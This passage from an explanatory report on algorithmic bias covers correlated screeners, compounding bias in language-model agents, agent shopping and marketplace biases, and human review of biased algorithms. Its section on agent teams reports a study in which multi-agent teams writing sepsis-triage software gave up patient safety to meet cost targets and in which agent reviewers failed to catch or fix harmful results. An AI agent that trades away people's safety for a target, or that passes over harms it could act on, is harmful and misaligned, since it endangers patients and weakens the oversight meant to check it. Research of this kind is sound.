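Group B gets a quarter fewer interviews than group A whether employers share one screener or use independent ones. With independent screeners, though, almost everyone in group B gets an interview somewhere, because the chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. An employer that checked only its own results would find the same error rates in both cases.

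A few employers who judge independently greatly reduce the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected everywhere. If five of the ten employers used copies of the same screener and the other five had independent screeners, the chance that all ten would reject a qualified applicant from group B would be 0.4 × 0.4⁵, or about 4 in 1,000. With two copies and eight independent screeners, it would be about 3 in 10,000. In practice the other screeners would share some errors, so the real chances would be higher.

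More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but each chooses its own features and settings, and Candidate Skills Match compares applicants with the posting for each job. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had any of the disputed features switched on. Judge Lin nonetheless found it plausible that the tools had a common component that put certain groups at a disadvantage. If so, changing the settings or the job posting might alter an applicant's grade without removing the bias.

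## Language-model agents that choose and act for people

Résumé-screening software usually makes one judgement about each applicant. An agent built on a language model can search for candidates, message some of them, read their replies and book interviews before its owner reviews any of these actions. Bias can enter at each step, and each later step depends on the earlier ones.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. The model makes a plan and outputs a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as personal agents that can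 handle travel, purchases and messages using stored information about the user.

The owner may still approve the last step, such as paying for a flight. By then the agent has decided which sites to search and which offers to leave out, so the owner reviews only the remaining offers.

### How small differences compound

Suppose a recruiting agent considers 1,000 equally qualified people from each of two groups, A and B. It decides whose profile to open, whom to message, whose reply to pursue, whom to call and whom to recommend. At each step it keeps 80% of the remaining people in group A and 76% of those in group B, so B's rate is 95% of A's.

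| People left after | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening profiles | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Messaging | 640 | 578 | 90% |
| Pursuing replies | 512 | 439 | 86% |
| Calling | 410 | 334 | 81% |
| Recommending | 328 | 254 | 77% |

As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Each of the agent's five steps would pass that test by itself, with a ratio of 0.95, but the whole process fails it because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. The gap is also easier to distinguish from chance after the last step, when it is 7.4 percentage points (3.7 times its standard error), than after the first, when it is 4 points (2.2 times).

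Differences compound like this only if the steps favour the same group. A step that favours group B would offset one that favours group A. If an agent is too strict with group B early on, only the group's strongest members may remain, and they then do better in later steps. An auditor therefore has to measure the whole chain as well as each step.

### What models answer and what agents do

A model can seem unprejudiced when questioned and still act on a stereotype. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested six models on four situations, including a flood warning and official advice not to join a protest. In the direct test, they told the model what someone had decided and asked which sex, race or political leaning that person most likely had. In the action test, the model wrote descriptions of 100 people from each group, then chose between two actions as each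 character.

GPT-4o showed a significant difference between groups in one of 12 direct tests, but in 11 of 12 action tests. Of its 100 Asian characters, 99 followed the advice to stay away from the protest, while none of its Black or Native American characters did. The much older GPT-3 showed significant differences in all 12 direct tests but only two action tests. Training seems to have taught later models to avoid stating stereotypes without removing them.

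The design of the tests probably exaggerates the contrast. The direct questions allowed the answer "unknown", but the characters had to choose. When the model described each character, the researchers also told it to consider how likely that person would be to evacuate. Without this instruction, GPT-4o's differences by sex and race in the flood test disappeared. And a model that plays a Black protester in a stereotyped way will not necessarily treat a Black customer worse.

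Playing a character is closer to the work of a personal agent, which has to guess what its user would want. Alexander and colleagues extended the method to everyday life. They took activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a choice between two actions for each activity. The model then made these choices while playing 20 characters from each group. They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all characters in the other political groups.

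That total does not measure how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for them and could rewrite a situation up to three times if it produced none. When they ran 306 of the situations on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the order of the groups was the same more than 92% of the time. Those models played the same characters, though, so some of the agreement may come from stereotypes in the descriptions.

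In 20 choices between a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent with this tendency might phone a Native American user's clinic instead of booking online, and text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. Neither choice does much harm, but over many errands the user would end up with fewer records to support a refund, appeal or complaint.

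Assigning an agent a persona may also affect how well it works. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested agents with 23 personas that differed in gender, origin, religion or profession, and found that a persona could make an agent perform worse on tasks where the persona was irrelevant.

Tests in which models decide about other people have found much less bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and from Llama 3.1 8B. Only the person's name varied, and it suggested one of six combinations of race and sex. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instructions showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. In these, candidates whose names suggested white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

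In one of those four combinations, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio below four-fifths. But this result comes from only 24 invented profiles.

Morla and colleagues also found no general increase in bias when they told models to reason step by step, imagine a panel's discussion or request more information. This is weak evidence about real agents because each decision was a single call to the model and no tools ran. The experiment could not have detected differences that compound over several steps.

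The same study corrects a statistical mistake that makes bias look larger than it is. A model may score the same application differently each time by chance. If these scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six scores differ by an average of 2.53 standard deviations, while two scores differ by an average of 1.13. Comparing the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs therefore gives a ratio of about 2.25 even if there is no bias. An earlier draft by Morla and colleagues had reported a ratio of roughly 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

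### Agents that recommend dearer options to wealthier users

A shopping agent can treat its own user differently from others who make the same request. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, whose finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods varied. Each agent could look up these details or read the user's emails before recommending five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes.

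Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended them flights that cost $198 more and insurance that cost $284 a month more. This might have been good service when the user had only mentioned a meeting in Chicago, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations still averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When users stated a maximum price in dollars, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, so a dollar limit seems to protect users better than asking for the cheapest flight.

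The effect of withholding information depended on which information was withheld. Without access to users' finances, the agents mostly stopped distinguishing between rich and poor. But hiding only employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details that remained. Emails could also reveal wealth. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it almost always chose the two about money, and its gap for flights was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox.

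Danks and London would probably call this a problem of focus. It can harm people who are not usually thought of as disadvantaged. In the flight and insurance tests, most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users rather than from recommending cheaper ones to poorer users.

### Bias among products and sellers

Agents can also favour a product for reasons unrelated to its merits. These choices systematically deviate from what the buyer wants, such as good value, but they are not bias against a group of people.

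For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels so they could separate the effect of position from everything else. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all more likely to choose products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. The researchers estimated that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4% of the time. Without position bias, it would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

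Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page, so it does not come only from how they read images. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's position could become better or worse overnight without any change to the shop.

Buyers can lose money directly. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Sellers can also exploit agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite product descriptions to attract AI buyers, and in a quarter of the experiments the product's market share rose significantly after one revision.

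The timing of an offer may matter even more than its position. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents negotiate with businesses, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer they received in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, at its least biased, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

An agent that accepts the first offer can't find out whether the next would have been cheaper. Suppose three equally good plumbers would charge $80, $90 and $100, and their offers arrive in random order. Always taking the first offer costs $90 on average, while waiting for all three and choosing the cheapest costs $80. A plumber who answers messages between jobs would also lose work to a firm with automatic replies, even if she charges less.

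Models may also prefer text written by other models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between human-written descriptions and ones written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for the same kind of item, such as a product or an academic paper. The models mostly chose the GPT-written descriptions. These were early models, so the size of the effect may be different today. If the preference persists, it would disadvantage sellers who write their own listings, even when their products are just as good.

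An agent that favors some products over others can also disadvantage a group of people if sellers in that group are more likely to reply slowly or write their own text. To detect this, a marketplace would have to compare sales by type of seller as well as by product.

### Can agents review other agents?

Human review is slow and expensive, so a company might use a second agent to check the first. But an agent with the information and power to change a decision may not use them.

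*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to sacrifice either safety or savings. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the other 73, the average would be $1,445.

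Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. A model's performance in one kind of team therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance in another.

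Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The agents tended to stick to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, notice harmful results or try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task.

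The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and name one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for acting on safety problems and authority to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues measured missed cases and misinformation, but not differences between groups. A safety lead would probably overlook such differences unless it had instructions to compare groups and the data to do so.

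### Bias in groups of agents

Discussion between agents can reduce bias or increase it. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three different models discuss people's credit risk or income until they agreed. On most measures, the typical group showed slightly less gender bias than its members did alone. But some groups were much more biased, up to ten times as much.

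The largest increases are ratios, so some may reflect a very small starting gap. In one example, three models with accuracy gaps of 11 to 12 points individually had a gap of 13 to 14 points as a group. In another, models with gaps of 10 to 11 points had a group gap of 8 to 9. Each test used only a few hundred people, so chance may explain some of these changes. Still, an organisation can't assume that a group of agents will be as fair as its members.

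In other experiments, bias grew as agents passed their reasoning along. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, asked chains of four agents to divide a probability among three people who differed in age, race and sex, for example to decide whose visa to prioritise. Later agents read the earlier agents' reasons and usually made the division more lopsided. An agent told to re-examine the others' work sometimes reduced the imbalance, but it grew again at the next step.

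This experiment was unusually likely to produce bias because its prompts told agents to consider age, race and sex, and the people they compared differed in little else. It is better evidence that agents reinforce one another's arbitrary preferences than that an ordinary team of agents would discriminate. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) also found that communication between agents could more than triple stereotyping on standard tests, and that more connections generally made it worse. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports collective bias in debates about investments.

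*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how bias in one agent spreads through a system that predicted whether students would pass a course. One agent explained patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a third acted as judge. The researchers secretly told some or all of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases, then measured how far the gap between male and female students' predicted failure rates shifted in the female students' favour.

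| Model | Sum of the shifts when each agent was biased separately | Shift when all three were biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction makes bias greater than the sum of its parts. Their results for mathematics students clearly support this only for Gemini 3. For three of the other models, the combined shift was smaller than the sum, and for GPT-5.4 it exceeded the sum by an amount that was small compared with the uncertainty.

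As a check, Wu and colleagues had a conventional statistical model make its own prediction, which the system used whenever it agreed with the predicting agent's. The judge decided the remaining cases. When only the predicting agent was biased, the shift was 74% smaller on average than in a simpler system without the statistical model or judge. The protection weakened when the judge was biased too. They acknowledge that the check reduces the risk but does not guarantee fairness.

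A reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. Language models tend to make the same errors, so a second one may approve the first one's biased decisions. A statistical model is less likely to share a language model's stereotypes, though it can have biases of its own.

### From simulations to real users

All of these experiments were simulations. Some used real data, such as credit records, but nobody's loan, job or medical treatment depended on the results, and none documents harm caused by a deployed agent. Real agents may infer a user's race or wealth from years of messages instead of receiving a short description, and they may act over many steps. These differences could increase their biases, but the messages could also give them enough information about the user to rely less on stereotypes.

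Researchers could test a deployed shopping agent for bias by sending it the same request from pairs of accounts that differ in one respect. They would have to repeat each request many times, because agents' choices vary by chance, and record the offers the agent rejected as well as the one it chose. Users can check some choices themselves, for example by looking up the price of another flight, but a plumber who lost a job because her offer arrived second may never learn the reason.

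## What human reviewers do with biased recommendations

Human review, which lawmakers and companies often propose as a remedy for biased software, works only if reviewers notice the bias and change the affected decisions. In one well-documented American case, doctors could compensate for a health-care algorithm's racial bias, but they changed the result very little.

### Doctors and a score that predicted cost

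In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw further information about each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

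The software did not use race and accurately predicted its target, the cost of a patient's care, so an auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because Black patients had poorer access to care or less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

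To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match the simulation, because it used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness, 26.7% of its highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 14.1% for a model trained in the same way to predict cost.

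Doctors could have reduced the bias by choosing the sickest patients among those with similar scores. The table compares actual enrollment with simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
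| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By predicted illness alone | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The share of enrolled patients who were Black was only about a tenth of the way from the share expected under random selection to the share expected under selection by predicted illness. Chance could easily explain such a small difference from random selection. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly selected patients would have been. Doctors may have had other good reasons for their choices, such as a patient's willingness to take part, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules.

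Changing the target reduced the disparity much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from a test of the revised model before any hospital had used it.

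### Why reviewers miss or add bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine when they have reason not to. A caseworker makes an error of commission by stopping a benefit because the software flagged it, even though a payslip in the file shows the claim is correct. The caseworker makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the software didn't flag it. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to make automation bias worse, while having to answer to other people reduces it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

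Reviewers who don't tend to defer to the software may still lack the information to correct it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes a tool for detecting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw these alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily judge the tool's overall performance. Racial bias in the algorithm Obermeyer studied would have been even harder to notice, because a doctor would have had to compare many Black and white patients with the same score.

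In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It used a risk model to select applications for staff to check, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no explanation for a high score. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff who didn't know that nationality had raised a score could hardly discount it. Since nationality was only one indicator, the finding does not establish how many parents the model selected because of it.

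Selective overriding, which means rejecting the software's advice more readily for some people than for others, can introduce bias even when the advice is fair. Suppose software recommends interviews for 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups. If managers reject five of those recommended in group A and 15 in group B, they interview 45 people from A and 35 from B. If they reject 10 from each group, they override the software just as often but treat the groups equally. An employer therefore can't judge its reviewers' fairness by how often they override the software.

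De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations based on risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. The difference between counties could have widened it even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants the same way.

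Overriding the software for one group can also be deliberate and defensible. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) recounts that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may accept that a young person is likely to reoffend and still consider them less to blame. Deciding whether selective overriding is biased requires a standard for the decision as well as for the prediction.

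### Volunteers who copied the software

In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. To find out what such review achieves, the researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform to screen résumés, and obtained usable data from 528.

In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five fictional male applicants. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified and the fifth was clearly unsuitable, so participants would normally choose more white applicants than non-white ones, or the reverse. They first chose without software and then with three sets of recommendations, which varied in how strongly they favoured one group. The researchers based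 the moderate level of bias on simulations with the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested.

The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white applicants, based on 1,526 usable rounds.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75% | 70% |
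| Strongly favoured white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly favoured non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the software favoured white applicants about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. They resisted only slightly when the software recommended every white applicant or none. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the probability of choosing mostly white applicants for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when strongly biased advice favoured non-white applicants.

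Participants could easily accept the software's recommendations because the qualified applicants were equally good. Using a recommendation to break a tie was not an obvious mistake in any single round, and no participant saw enough rounds to be sure of a pattern. Professional recruiters might have behaved differently. But they often have to choose quickly among similar applicants, which is when a biased recommendation could matter most.

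Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose. They seemed about 13% more willing to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is weak evidence that the test helps, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Professionals who mostly ignored it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants' data came from real people who had done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants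 had done.

One group of professionals had no software. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality. A third group saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, despite the warning. They followed neither very closely, and even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory model still affected who was successful. Without software, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory one replaced it with a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

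Biased software can create a disparity even if reviewers rarely follow it, because its recommendations consistently favor one group. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman for each place, follow the software in a tenth of their choices, and otherwise choose men and women equally often. If the software always recommends the man, men will get 55% of the places.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs some qualification, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without software. The fair model did not remove that influence, but there is no sign that it gave people a new way to act on their preferences.

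Reviewers also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory model. It correctly classified about 91% of the job applicants in the researchers' data, compared with about 85% for the fair model. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness when the two conflicted. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion, at least for reviewers who get a warning but no instructions on how to respond.

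### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Experienced reviewers are not always so easily influenced. Lee and colleagues studied 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in 2022. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict who would be admitted. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

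Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect could be as large as about one point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The experiment shows that officers did not simply obey the score, but the score may still have influenced them.

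The study also tested arbitrary differences between models, which are not the same as bias. If both models had marked down the same group, switching between them would not have revealed it. The officers may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but treated small differences as unimportant. The university had presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers also read recommendation letters, which the models did not use.

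### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

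A technical fault sometimes made the tool miscalculate its inputs, for example by treating a family's recorded history as zero. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with scores that were too low for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Later visits suggest that these decisions were right. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

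Workers were clearly better at noticing risks that the tool had missed than at dismissing risks it had exaggerated. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake, though some of the mistakenly marked families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

A widely cited 2022 study reported that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers reduced it to nine points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

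| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have alone, but about the same gap as before the county introduced it. They seem to have kept the software from widening the gap without narrowing it much themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool did not significantly narrow or widen racial disparities.

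The simulated figures assume that the county would have investigated every case rated high-risk, or 58% of children. In practice it investigated fewer than half, and a stricter cut-off could have produced a different gap. The tool appeared to be 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data, but was two points less accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

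*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. A low risk score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

European law relies heavily on human reviewers. Article 22 of the GDPR includes a right to a human decision, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Better together*, an article on the Act, explains that under Article 14, overseers should be able to understand and respond to anomalies, which could include unfair results.

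Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't provide the oversight these policies demand. Requiring human review may then reassure the public and help an agency justify a system whose faults nobody has fixed. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision, although that employee did not choose the software and may have had little chance to spot its mistake.

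Some experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers. Lee and colleagues cite one by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. In Michigan, staff who handled fraud cases applied the same rules as MiDAS, so their involvement added little protection. Green argues that before agencies use an algorithm, they should show that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

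One reply is that poor review may still be better than none. If an agency will use the software anyway, abolishing the review requirement would remove a safeguard without improving the system. Allegheny's workers caught errors that full automation would have let through, including some that no test before launch could have found because the fault arose in live use. If existing human decisions are biased, the delay from demanding proof in advance would also leave people subject to those decisions for longer.

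This reply is a good reason to keep reviewers, but not to treat their presence as evidence that a system is fair. In Kentucky, judges' discretion widened a racial gap, so human review does not guarantee even minimal protection. An agency could test its own arrangement by comparing each group's results with and without the reviewers' changes. If those changes make the results worse, telling reviewers to intervene more often would be a mistake.

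### When review helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why Allegheny's workers did well. They knew what the caller had said, and they could check the county's records for a family's real history when the tool wrongly treated it as blank. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The researchers could not test which of these mattered most. Workers who learn the job with the tool may become less skilled at judging cases without it.

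Independent information seems to help in other settings too. In a trial at Georgia State University described by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm identified students who might need help, and advisers decided whom to contact. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that the algorithm lacked. The volunteers who screened résumés had no such source of information and only four minutes to read.

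Reviewers also need to know how their decisions turn out. The European professionals complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the software's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. A recruiter who never learns how rejected applicants would have done has little chance to discover that the software underrates them.

Even skilled reviewers with enough time may need a different kind of information to correct for a tool that predicts the wrong thing. A worker could notice the wrong inputs to Allegheny's tool in one family's records, but the hospital's cost-based scores could be biased even if every input was correct. Obermeyer's simulations suggest giving doctors a prediction of each patient's illness alongside the cost-based score. If doctors had used it to choose among patients with similar scores, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black instead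 of 19.2%, without any doctor having to detect the bias.

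## Does autonomy make bias harder to find and correct?

Danks and London single out autonomous systems because nobody is there to notice a bias and compensate for it. Some economists argue nearly the opposite, that bias is easier to find and remove in software than in people. Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone outside the organisation can test the system and whether anyone knows which group each person belongs to.

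### What disappears with the reviewer

Without human review, errors that show up in a single file are harder to catch before a decision takes effect. An examiner who saw returned mail in a Michigan claimant's file might have hesitated to treat her silence as fraud, and Allegheny's call workers did catch wrong inputs. Reviewing decisions one at a time is less useful for finding bias, which rarely shows in one driver's ratings or one patient's score.

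A complex model's decisions may also come without reasons that a person could check. But MiDAS and Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, and both still ran for well over a year. The obstacle for Michigan's claimants was secrecy rather than complexity. People can also find bias in a model without understanding how it works. Researchers who did not know how language models scored résumés were still able to show that the scores depended on the name, because they could submit as many résumés as they liked.

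Speed makes a bad rule more harmful. If a rule wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, a caseworker who decides 20 applications a day will wrong two people a week, while software that decides 5,000 a day will wrong 100 people a day. An office would have to hire and train 250 caseworkers to do the same damage. Complaints also arrive faster. If one wronged person in 50 complains, the software generates two complaints a day, and the single caseworker generates one every 25 weeks. Speed can therefore help to expose a bias if someone sorts the complaints by cause and acts on them, which Australia's government failed to do with income averaging.

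People who don't know that software made a decision about them can't complain about it. This matters most where regulators rely on complaints, and less where outsiders can run their own tests. Women who never saw job adverts for mechanics on Facebook didn't know there was anything to report, but campaigners found the gender disparity by buying adverts themselves.

Responsibility for an automated decision is also easy to divide between the company that makes the software and the organization that uses it, as in the dispute over Workday's software. A caseworker who refuses a claim can at least be identified and has a manager. However, contracts and laws determine how responsibility is divided, and courts can reinterpret them, as the EU's Court of Justice did in a case about credit scores.

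### What software makes easier

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied both human and algorithmic bias. In a study published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job adverts with fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. He also worked on the 2019 study of the health-care score that predicted cost. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) recalls that the résumé study took months of faxing applications and setting up phone numbers before there was anything to analyse. The health-care study was a statistical exercise, equivalent to querying the software about hundreds of thousands of patients.

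The two cases also differed in how easily the bias could be corrected. The résumé study showed that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones did, and training people to overcome unconscious bias has had modest effects at best. The health-care researchers soon had a prototype that predicted a better target.

Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein had argued more generally in 2018 that well-regulated algorithms can help reduce discrimination. Software can keep a record of every input and output. An auditor can rerun the software with one input changed, such as the applicant's name, and its owner can update every copy at once. A hiring manager can't assess the same applicant afresh under another name, and may not know her own motives.

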